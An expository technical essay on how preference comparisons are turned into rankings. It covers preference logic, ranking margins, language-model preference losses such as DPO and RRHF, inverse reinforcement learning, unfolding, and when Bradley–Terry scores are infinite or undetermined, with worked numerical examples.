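Suppose a woman prefers a raincoat to an umbrella when she has boots and when she doesn't, but prefers an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them. If a preference for the raincoat required every raincoat outfit to be better than every umbrella outfit, she wouldn't have one. With other things equal, we compare only outfits that match on boots, and she prefers the raincoat in both comparisons. This example contains a strict preference and satisfies the restricted form of amplification, so the restricted form doesn't rule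 out every strict preference.

Under this meaning, the amplification proof is still valid, but its last line is only vacuously true. No outcome fits a contradiction, so "every outcome that fits it is better than every outcome that fits it" holds because there are no such outcomes. Asymmetry fails here, but only because there is nothing to compare. Van Benthem and colleagues call this a harmless caveat, since it's unclear what it would mean to prefer a contradiction.

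The disjunction proof fails at its first line. Bienvenu and colleagues allow both weak and strict comparisons in a similar logic, where each comparison lists what to hold fixed. If the list is empty, "short answers are at least as good as short answers" means that all short answers are equally good, which may well be false. Their logic uses such statements to express indifference. The statement is a truism only when the list fixes everything, because each answer is then compared only with itself.

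Of von Wright's other principles, distribution still holds under this reading, but expansion holds in only one direction. Transitivity holds if all the comparisons keep the same things fixed and some outcome fits the middle description, but it can fail if each comparison has its own list of things to keep fixed. Van Benthem and colleagues give an example with three descriptions in which the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third, but the first is not better than the third, because one outcome fits both and would have to be better than itself.

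Expansion also causes a problem when one description implies the other. Most people would rather work hard and earn a lot of money than simply work hard. Removing the overlap from both descriptions means comparing a contradiction with working hard without earning a lot. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a remedy that Sven Ove Hansson (not Bengt Hansson) proposed in 1989. His rule removes the overlap from a description only if something possible remains, and otherwise leaves that description unchanged. The example then compares working hard and earning a lot with working hard without earning a lot, which is presumably what the speaker meant.

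### Comparing the best outcomes

Halpern keeps free substitution but changes the rule for comparing sets. Under the new rule, a set A is at least as good as a set B if, for every outcome in B, A contains one that is at least as good. When the sets are finite and all outcomes are ranked, this means comparing the best outcome in each set.

The first line of the disjunction proof still holds, since every set is at least as good as itself, but the second fails because p may contain nothing as good as the best outcome in q. The rule about "or" now holds only on the right side of a comparison, which isn't enough to rule out every strict preference.

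For strict preference, Halpern requires A to be nonempty and to contain a strictly better outcome for every outcome in B. If A could be empty, the empty set would be better than itself, because it contains no outcomes to beat. Under Halpern's definition, a contradiction is never better than anything, so step 4 of the amplification proof is false. The earlier step that fails is amplification. Suppose the two outfits without boots swapped values, so that the umbrella was worth 1 and the raincoat 0. The raincoat would still be better overall, since its best outfit is worth 3 against 2, but it would be worse for someone without boots.

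Infinite sets need one more condition. Without it, an endless series of outcomes, each better than the one before, would count as better than itself, because every outcome in the set is followed by a better one. To prevent this, Halpern also requires that nothing in B be better than the outcome chosen from A. No outcome in the endless series meets this requirement, so the set does not count as better than itself.

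Halpern was mainly interested in likelihood, and his rule is sensible for that purpose because adding ways for an event to happen never makes it less likely. His remark that different readings of the order on outcomes, including desirability, seem to have much the same properties is less convincing when we compare sets. Under his rule, "a free meal or food poisoning" is at least as good as "a free meal". That is right if the person chooses between the two, but clearly wrong if chance decides.

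A 2021 proposal by Shi and Sun, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also considers the worst outcomes. For A to be at least as good as B, each outcome in B must have one in A that is at least as good, and each outcome in A must have one in B that is no better. The free meal alone is then better than the free meal or food poisoning. The disjunction proof still fails at its second line whenever q has a better best outcome than p. But the proposal leaves many pairs of sets unranked, because one set has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome.

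### Comparing averages

Suzuki (2008), in *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics*, gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how desirable it is. The utility of a description is the average utility of the outcomes that fit it, weighted by their probabilities. One description is at least as good as another if its utility is at least as high.

If p and q can't both be true, the utility of "p or q" lies between the utilities of p and q. So if "p or q" is at least as good as r, at least one of p and q must be too, but the other may be much worse. Suzuki proves this weaker form of distribution, with "one or the other" in place of "both", for mutually exclusive descriptions.

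The disjunction proof does not work with the weaker form. We could conclude at most that either p or q is at least as good as "p or q" from the fact that "p or q" is at least as good as itself. This only means that the better of the two is at least as good as their average.

Even the weaker form can fail when descriptions overlap. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 9 and 0. Let p describe the first two and q the last two, so that both include the good outcome. Each averages 4.5, but "p or q" covers all three outcomes and counts the good one only once, so it averages 3. If r has a utility of 4, it is better than "p or q" but worse than both p and q.

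The amplification proof fails too. Suzuki defines utilities only for descriptions that fit at least one outcome, so a contradiction has no utility to compare. Averages also violate amplification in ordinary cases, sometimes completely. Suppose that experts write 90% of the answers that cite a source and only 10% of those that don't, and that the answers have these average utilities:

| | By an expert | By a beginner | All answers |
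|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Cites no source | 9 | 3 | 3.6 |

Answers that cite a source are much better on average, but worse among both experts' answers and beginners' answers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Amplification rules it out by requiring a preference to hold in both groups.

One of the inference rules in Suzuki's paper would again rule out every strict preference. It lets us conclude that q is not preferred to p whenever p implies q. Every description implies a tautology such as "it is raining or it isn't", so the tautology is never preferred to p or to "not p". But the tautology's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of p and "not p", so it can be at or below both only if they are equal. Every description that could be true or false would therefore have the same utility. The rule is almost certainly a misprint, because Suzuki's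 definition of utility doesn't support it, but it would be easy to copy into a program.

### When this matters for learning from comparisons

These problems don't arise in most preference models, because people compare particular options. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that "p is preferred to q" is straightforward when each description fits exactly one outcome. In the cooking example, nobody compared "A or B" with anything, and a Bradley–Terry model gives scores only to A, B and C, so neither proof applies.

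The problems begin when someone turns comparisons of particular options into general principles, such as "short answers are better than long ones", and uses them to rank new options. Suppose answers A and B are both short, and readers preferred A in 3 of 4 comparisons. If a program applies each "at least as good as" principle to every pair of answers that fits it, then "short answers are at least as good as short answers" implies that A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, so the two tie despite the readers' preference. A programmer could easily add that principle without noticing the problem, since it looks like a truism.

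The right repair depends on how the comparisons were collected. If readers compared ordinary answers that differed in many ways, the data are mostly evidence about averages over the mix of answers they saw. A principle learned from these data may fail for each type of answer separately, as in the table of experts and beginners. If readers compared answers that were identical except for one feature, the data support a principle that holds when other things are equal, which stays valid when the mix of answers changes.

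A few principles of the second kind can be enough to rank every alternative. AI researchers often write such principles as a CP-net, a diagram that shows which value of each feature is better and which other features this depends on. Bienvenu and colleagues show that CP-nets correspond to a simple part of their logic, and one of their examples has the same structure as this one. Suppose that, other things equal, an answer with a recipe is better than one without. Photos improve an answer that has a recipe but are a distraction in one that doesn't. These three principles rank all four combinations, from best to worst: a recipe with photos, a recipe without photos, neither, and photos without a recipe.

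Preferences that hold only with other things equal often leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose short answers are better than long ones and sourced answers are better than unsourced ones, other things equal. Then a short, sourced answer is the best of the four combinations and a long, unsourced one is the worst, but these preferences don't determine whether a short, unsourced answer is better than a long, sourced one. To find out, someone has to ask readers to compare the two.

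## Constraints that a constant score function satisfies

Knowing that short answers and sourced answers are each better, other things equal, doesn't settle how much length a source is worth. One way to settle it is to give each feature a weight and add up the weighted features. An answer with feature values x then has the score w·x, where w is the list of weights, and "i is at least as good as j" becomes the constraint

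w·(x_i − x_j) ≥ 0.

If every weight is zero, the left side is zero for any two answers. The trivial model therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind, even when the comparisons contradict each other. A program that searches for suitable weights can return this model and report success.

Reading each comparison as "better than" changes ≥ to > and rules out zero weights, but the weights can still be tiny. If some weights satisfy all the strict constraints, they still do after being divided by any large number, so the scores can be arbitrarily close to equal. A program that minimizes the size of the weights will keep shrinking them, because every acceptable set can be made smaller.

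### A margin of 1

The standard remedy is to require a lead of at least 1 in every comparison, and then to choose the smallest weights that achieve this. The size of the weights, ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the three cooking answers have these features, and readers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C:

| | Sources cited | Length (hundreds of words) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
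| A | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −0.8 |

With a weight of w₁ for sources and w₂ for length, the constraints are

- A over B: 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1
- B over C: −w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1
- A over C: w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1.

The smallest solution is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.6, which has size 1 and gives the scores in the table. To check that nothing smaller works, we can add 0.6 times the constraint for A over B to 0.4 times the one for B over C, which gives 0.8w₁ − 0.6w₂ ≥ 1. The left side is the dot product of w with a vector of size 1, so it can't exceed ‖w‖, and ‖w‖ must be at least 1.

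The margin of 1 is arbitrary. A margin of 10 would multiply the weights and scores by 10 without changing the ordering. Fixing ‖w‖ at 1 and maximizing the smallest lead gives weights in the same proportions.

Now suppose another reader prefers C to A. No weights can put each of these answers ahead of the other, so the method has to allow some slack, which is the amount by which a comparison misses its margin. A ranking support vector machine minimizes

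½‖w‖² + K × (total slack),

where K is the price of slack. The weights 0.8 and −0.6 now need a slack of 3, because A leads C by 2 when the new comparison requires it to trail by 1. Weights of 0.2 and −0.4 also need a total slack of 3, and they are much smaller, so for any K of at least 0.2 the method chooses them. They put C last but give A and B the same score. A won the only comparison between the two, so this tie is an artefact of preferring small weights. If K is below 0.2, the best weights are K and −2K, which approach zero as slack gets cheaper, and the trivial model returns.

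### Losses at the constant model

The slack that a comparison needs is max(0, 1 − lead), which machine learning researchers call the hinge loss. Choosing a loss function therefore also determines whether a constant model is acceptable. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, set out four losses for training language models on comparisons. In each, ρ measures how far the preferred answer is ahead, and β is a positive setting that the developer chooses:

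| Method | Loss | Value when ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | perceptron, max(0, −ρ) | 0 |
| SLiC | hinge, max(0, β − ρ) | β |
| DPO | logistic, −log σ(βρ) | 0.693 |
| IPO | squared, (ρ − 1/(2β))² | 1/(4β²) |

Here σ is the logistic function, so the logistic loss is the one that fits a Bradley–Terry model. In a reward model, ρ would be the difference between the two answers' scores. In SLiC, ρ is the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. RRHF first adjusts the probabilities for length, and DPO and IPO measure the ratio relative to the reference model.

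The hinge, logistic and squared losses all fall as ρ rises above zero, so training moves away from a constant model. The perceptron loss is already at its minimum when ρ is zero, because it penalizes a wrong order but not a tie, like the constraint w·(x_i − x_j) ≥ 0. With DPO's version of ρ, training on the perceptron loss would never begin, because the model starts as a copy of the reference model and ρ is zero for every pair.

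Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) left the margin out of the ranking loss in *RRHF* because they had found good results without one and tuning it takes time. Their method scores an answer by its average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). If a language model gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability at every step, every answer would score −10.4 and the ranking loss would be zero, even though the model would write gibberish.

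RRHF excludes this solution by adding a second term to the loss, the cross-entropy of the best answer to each prompt. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. The gibberish model's cross-entropy would be 10.4 per token, far higher than that of any usable language model. The term affects only the best answer, so ordering the others still depends on the ranking loss.

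In practice, RRHF did learn to rank. Yuan and colleagues used it to train Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on answers that a reward model had scored. Alpaca's probabilities put the better answer first in 45% of test pairs before training and 62% after, compared with 68% for the reward model. Removing the ranking loss in a similar run lowered the average reward of Alpaca's answers from −1.03 to −1.14, close to the −1.18 it had before training, so the ranking loss produced most of the improvement. This experiment doesn't test whether the model would become trivial without the cross-entropy term, though giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight made the results worse in preliminary runs.

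In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the margin and set it to 1, so the preferred summary has to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. A constant model has a loss of 1 on every comparison. They also added a cross-entropy term, mainly to keep the model close to its starting point. Richardson and colleagues note that methods without a reference model usually include such a term.

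### Rewards that explain any behaviour

The zero solution was already known in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her actions. It treats each action as evidence that the action was at least as good as the alternatives, so the constraints are again weak inequalities.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Let R list the reward in each state, let P₁ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions, and let P_a contain those under some other action a. The condition for every such a is

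(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total reward to expect from each state onwards, so the condition compares where the two actions lead. Zero reward satisfies it, as does any constant reward, because every state is then equally valuable.

Suppose a woman can go to her office or her home each morning, wherever she is, and always goes to the office. The condition then simplifies to R(office) ≥ R(home), an ordinary pairwise comparison that allows equality. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so observing her for longer wouldn't rule out a zero reward.

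To solve this problem, Ng and Russell used linear programming to efficiently find the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the others. This resembles the margin, which fixes the gap and shrinks the weights, but their method limits the size of the rewards and widens the gap. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the office gets 1 and the home gets −1. The limits determine these values, since the woman's behaviour shows only which place she prefers.

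We can also rule out constant rewards without a margin by assuming that people choose somewhat randomly but favour better options. Under this assumption, if the rewards were equal, the woman would go to each place half the time, which her record contradicts. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of model to argue that the constant-reward example makes the problem look more hopeless than it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one can recover the reward up to a constant by observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

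### Maps that place every item at the same distance

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to map preferences. Multidimensional unfolding, which grew out of work by Clyde Coombs in 1950, represents people and items as points, with each person closer to the items she prefers. The input is often only a ranking from each person, so the program can replace her ranks with any numbers that don't reverse their order. It places the points so that the distances match those numbers.

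A constraint against reversing the order of the ranks still allows ties, so the program can replace every rank with the same number, put all the people at one point and all the items at another, and get a perfect fit. Busing (2010) proves in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding* that a perfect fit with equal distances exists exactly when the program may add a constant to the data. For example, it can multiply the data by zero, add 5, and place every person 5 units from every item. Conversely, equal distances fit perfectly only if the program can turn all the data into that same constant. Giving some data points more weight doesn't prevent this, because the weights multiply errors that are already zero.

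Joseph Kruskal and Douglas Carroll tried to fix this in 1969 by dividing the error by the variance of the distances. The ratio is then undefined (zero divided by zero) when all the distances are equal. But Jan de Leeuw showed in 1983 that it can stay low for maps arbitrarily close to that case, so the method excludes exactly equal distances but still allows nearly equal ones.

Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005), in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation*, instead multiplied the error by the penalty

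1 + ω/υ²,

where υ is the standard deviation of the transformed data divided by their mean, and ω sets the strength. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the same variance as 101, 102 and 103, but with ω = 0.5 the penalty is 4 for the small numbers and about 7,800 for the large ones. Adding a large constant therefore no longer pays. In the version that Busing recommends, making the numbers ten times more alike may cut the error tenfold, but it raises the penalty about a hundredfold.

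Busing compared several programs on a standard dataset in which 42 people ranked 15 breakfast items. A program that used Kruskal and Carroll's ratio placed 15 of the people at nearly the same distance from every item except the one they liked least. The new penalty spread the items out and raised the average rank correlation, one of Busing's measures of fit, from 0.62 to 0.80. Kruskal and Carroll's measure of error rose from 0.40 to 0.56, so someone who judged the maps by that measure would have chosen the less informative one.

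A penalty that is too strong creates a different artefact by pushing the transformed ranks towards equal steps. In simulations without noise, where each person's ranks had their own transformation, two of the strongest settings never recovered the true map from random starting points. Moderate settings recovered it in 95% to 99% of runs.

Some earlier maps may have looked informative only by accident. In *Unfolding Degeneracies' History*, Busing and Van Deun report Willem Heiser's conjecture that published maps avoided the trivial solution because researchers had stopped the program before it converged. But Van Deun, Groenen and colleagues (2005), in *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model*, argue that some maps that look degenerate fit well and contain information that a different kind of plot can reveal. Distances that are nearly but not exactly equal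 can still differ in a systematic way.

### Too few comparisons from each person

Even after a margin has excluded the zero solution, the comparisons may not determine anything about the quantity one wants to learn. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove a striking result of this kind. As in unfolding, each person has an unknown ideal point u and prefers the items closest to it, but here the items' d coordinates are already known. The unknown is how to measure distance. Everyone shares the same rule, under which the squared distance from item x to u is

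(x − u)ᵀM(x − u).

The matrix M sets the weight of each feature and each pair of features, and it must make the distance between any two distinct points positive.

If each person makes d or fewer comparisons, every such M fits the data perfectly, even with infinitely many people. This holds even if people report without error exactly how much closer one item is than the other in squared distance, which gives more information than a simple choice between the items. The items must be in general position, meaning that the differences between compared items are linearly independent unless the comparisons form a cycle. Almost every finite set of items meets this condition.

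The proof rests on counting equations. For items x and x′, the difference between the squared distances is

xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + v·(x − x′), where v = −2Mu.

If we replace M with another matrix, the first two terms change, and v must change to offset them in each comparison. This gives at most d equations for the d unknown entries of v. When the differences x − x′ are linearly independent, these equations have a solution. Comparisons that complete a cycle add no further constraint, because their answers already follow from the others.

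Suppose the items are cakes whose sweetness runs from 0 to 1, so that d = 1 and M is a single positive number. A person reports that the cake at 0 is closer to her ideal than the cake at 1, by 0.6 in squared distance. Her ideal could be 0.2 with M = 1, or 0.4 with M = 3. Asking a second person doesn't help, because her ideal point is another unknown.

Pooling people's answers becomes useful once each person makes d + 1 suitable comparisons, because this gives one more equation than there are unknowns in her ideal point. M contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. With 10 features that is 55 numbers, so 55 people who make 11 comparisons each can be enough if their answers are exact and the items are varied enough. With 1,000 features, each person would have to make more than 1,000 comparisons.

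Wang and colleagues found a way around this when the items form groups that vary in only a few directions, as products in the same category might. Within a group that varies in r directions, a person behaves as if she had an ideal point inside the group, even if her real one is elsewhere. Each person then needs only r + 1 comparisons within a group. Different people can compare items in different groups, and one can combine the results into M if the groups together cover enough directions.

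The tests used synthetic data with 10 features, 80 groups of items that each varied in one direction, and noisy choices between two items. Two comparisons per person were enough for good recovery when enough people took part. The method still worked when items lay slightly outside their groups but could fail when they lay far outside, so its usefulness depends on how closely real items fit into such groups.

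### What a margin leaves open

A margin fixes the scale of the scores, but it doesn't ensure that the ordering is correct. If we reverse all three comparisons of the cooking answers, the smallest weights become −0.8 and 0.6. These weights are the same size as the original ones and satisfy the reversed constraints with the same margin, so we couldn't tell from the fit that every label was wrong.

Correct comparisons can also fail to determine how new answers rank. Suppose D cites four sources in 600 words. The fitted weights give it a score of −0.4, below B's 0.2. Weights of 5 and −2 also meet all three constraints, but they give D a score of 8 and B a score of 3. The readers' choices are compatible with both orders, and the program puts B ahead only because the fitted weights are smaller. The equal leads of A over B and B over C also result from choosing small weights, since the readers never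 reported how much better one answer was.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained directly on human comparisons of summaries written by other models. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length. They suspect that the other models' summaries differed too much from what their own model would write. Training with the same margin of 1 on ranked samples from their own starting model did converge.

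## Infinite and undetermined scores in the Bradley–Terry model

A margin fixes the gap between the winner's and loser's scores in advance. The Bradley–Terry model has no margin and instead estimates these gaps from how often each option won. This usually rules out constant scores without an extra constraint, but for some sets of comparisons no best-fitting scores exist.

### Expected and observed wins

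Suppose option i has won w_ij of its n_ij comparisons with option j, and let p_ij be the model's probability that i beats j. Raising i's score slightly lowers the log loss at a rate of 1 − p_ij for each win over j and raises it at a rate of p_ij for each defeat. The net rate is n_ij p_ij − w_ij. At the best scores, these rates must cancel out across all of i's opponents, which gives

Σ_j n_ij p_ij = W_i,

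where W_i is i's total number of wins. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain, the best scores make every option's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Constant scores predict that each option wins half of its comparisons, so they solve the equations only if each option really did. Suppose readers compare each pair of A, B and C four times, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C by 3 to 1. A then has 6 wins, B has 4 and C has 2. By symmetry B's score lies halfway between the others, so we can call the scores a, 0 and −a. The equation for A is

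4σ(a) + 4σ(2a) = 6,

where σ is the logistic function. The solution is a ≈ 0.756. The model then gives A a 68% chance against B and an 82% chance against C, although A won 75% of the time against each. It matches each option's total exactly, but not the results of individual pairs.

### Ford's condition

If an option has won every comparison, no finite scores can make its expected wins equal its observed wins. Finite scores always give it less than a 100% chance of winning each comparison, so its expected wins are always too low.

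The same problem affects groups, and *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a short proof. An option's strength is the exponential of its score, and the probability that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Suppose a group has won all of its comparisons with the other options, and we double the strength of everyone in the group. This doesn't change the probabilities for comparisons within the group, where both strengths double, or between outsiders, where neither does. But it makes every win by the group over an outsider more probable, so the fit improves. Doubling the strengths again always improves the fit further, so no finite scores fit best.

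If nobody has compared the group with the outsiders, doubling its strengths changes nothing, which is why its position relative to them is undetermined.

Ford's condition, that the comparison graph is strongly connected, rules out both infinite and undetermined scores. It means that however we divide the options into two nonempty groups, at least one option in each group has beaten an option in the other.

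To see why Ford's condition is sufficient, suppose m options and N comparisons satisfy it, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. When the options are listed by score, at least one gap between neighbours is R/(m − 1) or more. By Ford's condition, some option below that gap has beaten one above it, and the log loss on that upset alone is greater than R/(m − 1). Equal scores have a total loss of 0.693N, so any scores with R above 0.693N(m − 1) are worse. We therefore need to search only a limited range, and a best set of scores must exist within it. This set is unique, apart from a constant added to every score, because the loss is strictly convex in the leads.

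Upsets therefore keep the scores finite. An option must lose at least once for its lead to have a limit, and every group of options must lose at least once to an option outside the group.

### How the likelihood and the logic disagree

The Bradley–Terry model is a kind of logistic regression, where statisticians call the problem of infinite estimates separation. UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* describes complete separation as a case where some combination of predictors divides the outcomes perfectly. For example, if every student who studied for more than ten hours passed an exam and everyone else failed, the estimated effect of studying has no upper limit.

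Butler and Whelan apply Albert and Anderson's 1984 theory. They look for numbers β that satisfy β_i − β_j ≥ 0 whenever i has beaten j. Under complete separation, some β satisfies every constraint strictly, and the model can give every recorded result a probability arbitrarily close to 100%. Under quasi-complete separation, some constraints can be strict but others must be equalities, so only some fitted probabilities approach 100%. If the only solutions have all the β equal, the data overlap, and the best scores are finite and unique.

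These are the same weak constraints that constant scores always satisfy. When the constant solution is the only one, the transitive closure makes all the options equal, but the Bradley–Terry model works properly. The two methods compare any pair of options X and Y as follows:

| Paths of arrows | Transitive closure | Fitted chance that X beats Y |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y and Y to X | X and Y tie | Between 0% and 100% |
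| X to Y only | X ranks above Y | 100% |
| Neither | Unranked | Undetermined |

In the example where every pair splits 3 to 1, arrows run in both directions between all three options, so the closure ties them, whereas the fitted scores are 0.756, 0 and −0.756. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the closure ranks them A, B, C, but the scores diverge. Even the ratio of A's lead over B to B's lead over C is undetermined, because the two leads can grow at different rates.

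The methods disagree because the closure depends only on whether one option has ever beaten another, while the likelihood also depends on how often. Suppose A beats B ten times, B beats C ten times, and C beats A once. C's win ties all three options in the closure, but it also makes the scores finite, with A about 2.2 above B and B about 2.2 above C.

The last row of the table can apply even when comparisons link all the options. If A and B have each beaten C every time but have never been compared with each other, any probability that A beats B fits the data equally well. A program will still report scores for both, but the difference between them depends on the scores it started from and when it stopped fitting.

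Butler and Whelan note that a fitting program usually reaches its iteration limit because some of the estimates don't exist. They recommend first searching the graph for paths, which takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of options. One can then report a fitted probability of 100% where a path between two options runs in only one direction, and fit ordinary scores within each strongly connected group.

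Extra parameters can become infinite too. Some versions of the model include an advantage for the option that comes first. If a judge always picks the first option, the best estimate of that advantage is infinite, and the options' scores can take any value.

Counting each tie as half a win for both sides helps keep scores finite, because it adds arrows in both directions. If A has five wins and one tie against B, A is credited with 5.5 wins to 0.5 and leads by ln 11, or about 2.40, but if the tie is dropped, the lead is infinite.

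### What a penalty adds

The usual remedy is regularization. Suppose A has beaten B once and never lost, and let d be A's lead. Adding a ridge penalty of (λ/2)d² to the log loss gives a finite minimum where

1 / (1 + e^d) = λd.

The solution depends heavily on λ, the strength of the penalty:

| λ | A's lead | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
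| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

All four rows describe the same single comparison. It puts A ahead, but the penalty determines the size of the lead, which is therefore degenerate.

Fang and colleagues point out that regularization is closely related to a Bayesian prior. Here the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any comparisons, that leads follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Setting λ to 0.1 means expecting typical leads of about 3, and setting it to 0.01 means expecting about 10. This is a reasonable way to choose λ with evidence about typical leads, but people often choose it for convenience.

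More wins should reduce the penalty's influence, and they do if the program sums the loss over comparisons. Ten straight wins at λ = 0.1 then give A the same lead as one win at λ = 0.01. But if the program averages the loss instead, ten straight wins give A the same lead as one win at the same λ.

A ridge penalty on the scores themselves also hides missing comparisons. If no reader has compared D or E with A, B or C, the penalty is smallest when each group's scores average zero. The program then reports that the two groups are equally good on average, although no comparisons support this.

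### Adding imaginary wins

Another remedy, which Gregory Conner and Christopher Grant proposed in 2000, is to add a small number ε of wins to both sides of every pair, including pairs that nobody had compared. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, shows that the choice of ε can then change the ranking. In his example, option 1 beats option 2 by two wins to one, option 4 beats option 3 by the same margin, and option 1 beats option 4 in their only comparison. With ε = 0.1 the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, but with ε = 0.5 options 2 and 4 swap places.

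Yan instead adds wins only to pairs that somebody has compared. In his example, the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 for every ε. This agrees with the record, since option 2 has beaten option 1, option 1 has beaten option 4, and no chain of wins leads from option 4 back to either. The gaps between scores still depend on ε. Option 1 leads option 4 by 0.41 when ε is 2, 2.40 when it is 0.1, and 6.91 when it is 0.001.

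Yan applied the method to the 2008 season of the National Football League, in which the Detroit Lions won no games. He set ε to 0.329, which gave each team about a third of an extra win against every opponent it played. This is a substantial addition because most pairs met only once or twice.

He also states that the extra wins never change the ranking when Ford's condition already holds. This is true for a small enough ε if no two scores are equal, but not for every ε. Suppose X beats Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and beats Z in 8 of 13. The odds are 1.5 for X over Y and 1.6 for X over Z, so Y ranks above Z. With two extra wins on each side, the odds become 602 to 402 (about 1.50) and 10 to 7 (about 1.43), and Z ranks above Y, because the extra wins change the odds more for the pair with fewer comparisons.

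### Soft labels and random answers

With soft labels of 0.9, each win counts as 0.9 of a win and 0.1 of a loss. An unbeaten record, whether of one win or a thousand, then gives a fitted probability of 90% and a lead of ln 9, or about 2.20. The method also shrinks leads that were already finite. For example, a record of 3 to 1 gives a lead of 0.85, where the ordinary model gives 1.10.

With soft labels, choosing one item over another can reduce the chosen item's lead. If A beats B once and B beats C once, each lead is 2.20, so A leads C by 4.39 and has a fitted 98.8% chance of beating it. If a reader then chooses A over C, the new label sets A's target chance at only 90%, so A's lead over C falls to 3.27.

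A third approach is to assume that people sometimes answer at random. When Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons in 2017, they assumed that 10% of answers were random. The chance that a reader picks A is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which stays between 5% and 95%. This limits the effect of a careless answer, since the loss on one comparison can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0.

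Assuming that some answers are random doesn't make the lead finite. After one win, the loss keeps falling towards −ln 0.95, or 0.051, as A's lead grows, so the best lead is still infinite. The assumption can even create infinite leads where the ordinary model gives finite ones. If A has beaten B 20 times and lost once, the ordinary model gives a lead of 3.0. But A has won 95.2% of the comparisons, and under the random-answer assumption every finite lead gives A less than a 95% chance of winning, so the best lead is infinite. The assumption also increases smaller leads. For a record of 3 to 1, it gives 1.25 instead of 1.10. Soft labels also allow for mistaken judgements, but they reduce these leads.

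### How many comparisons are enough

Researchers can check Ford's condition only after they collect the results. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, predict whether it will hold from the true scores and the planned comparisons. They weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the true chance that the first option wins. An even match gets a weight of 0.25 and a match with a 99% favourite gets about 0.01, so about 25 of these lopsided matches weigh as much as one even match. This fits Ford's condition, because lopsided matches rarely produce the upsets that keep scores finite.

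These weights define the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the comparisons provide about the scores. If its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is at least 2 ln(m)/N, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√m. For m = 10,000 options, this bound is 2%.

The guarantee is conservative. Comparing every pair of 27 equally good options once is just enough to meet its condition, and it then bounds the probability of failure at 38%. The actual probability is about one in a million, because failure would almost always require some option to win or lose all 26 of its comparisons. The guarantee is more useful for large, irregular sets of comparisons, where there is no simple way to calculate the probability.

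Finite scores can still be very inaccurate. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in every lead at once by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor. Four comparisons between A and B act as parallel resistors with a combined resistance of 1/4 ohm. If the only route from A to C goes through B, with four comparisons on each link, the resistance from A to C is 1/2 ohm. Up to a constant factor, the error in the lead of i over j is at most

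√(R_ij ln m) + (ln m)²/g,

where R_ij is the resistance between them. The spectral gap g is a measure of how well the whole graph holds together, and it is small when only a few comparisons link two large parts. The bound holds with high probability if the true scores stay within a fixed range and g is much larger than (ln m)².

The first term depends on the pair. If the graph is well connected and nobody has compared any pair twice, R_ij is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are the numbers of comparisons involving each option. So the estimated lead of one option over another can be accurate even if nobody has compared the two directly. The second term affects every pair. Han and colleagues show that the two terms can differ greatly in size, using a lopsided design in which two options are each compared with all the others and no other pairs are compared.

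If the pairs are a random sample, each of the m options needs roughly ln m comparisons for the graph to be connected, and the theory requires many more than (ln m)². For 10,000 options, ln m is about 9 and (ln m)² is about 85, out of 9,999 possible opponents. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theory describes what happens as m grows and does not specify the constants. Unlike much earlier work, it covers cases where some options appear far more often than others.

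### When no scores fit the data

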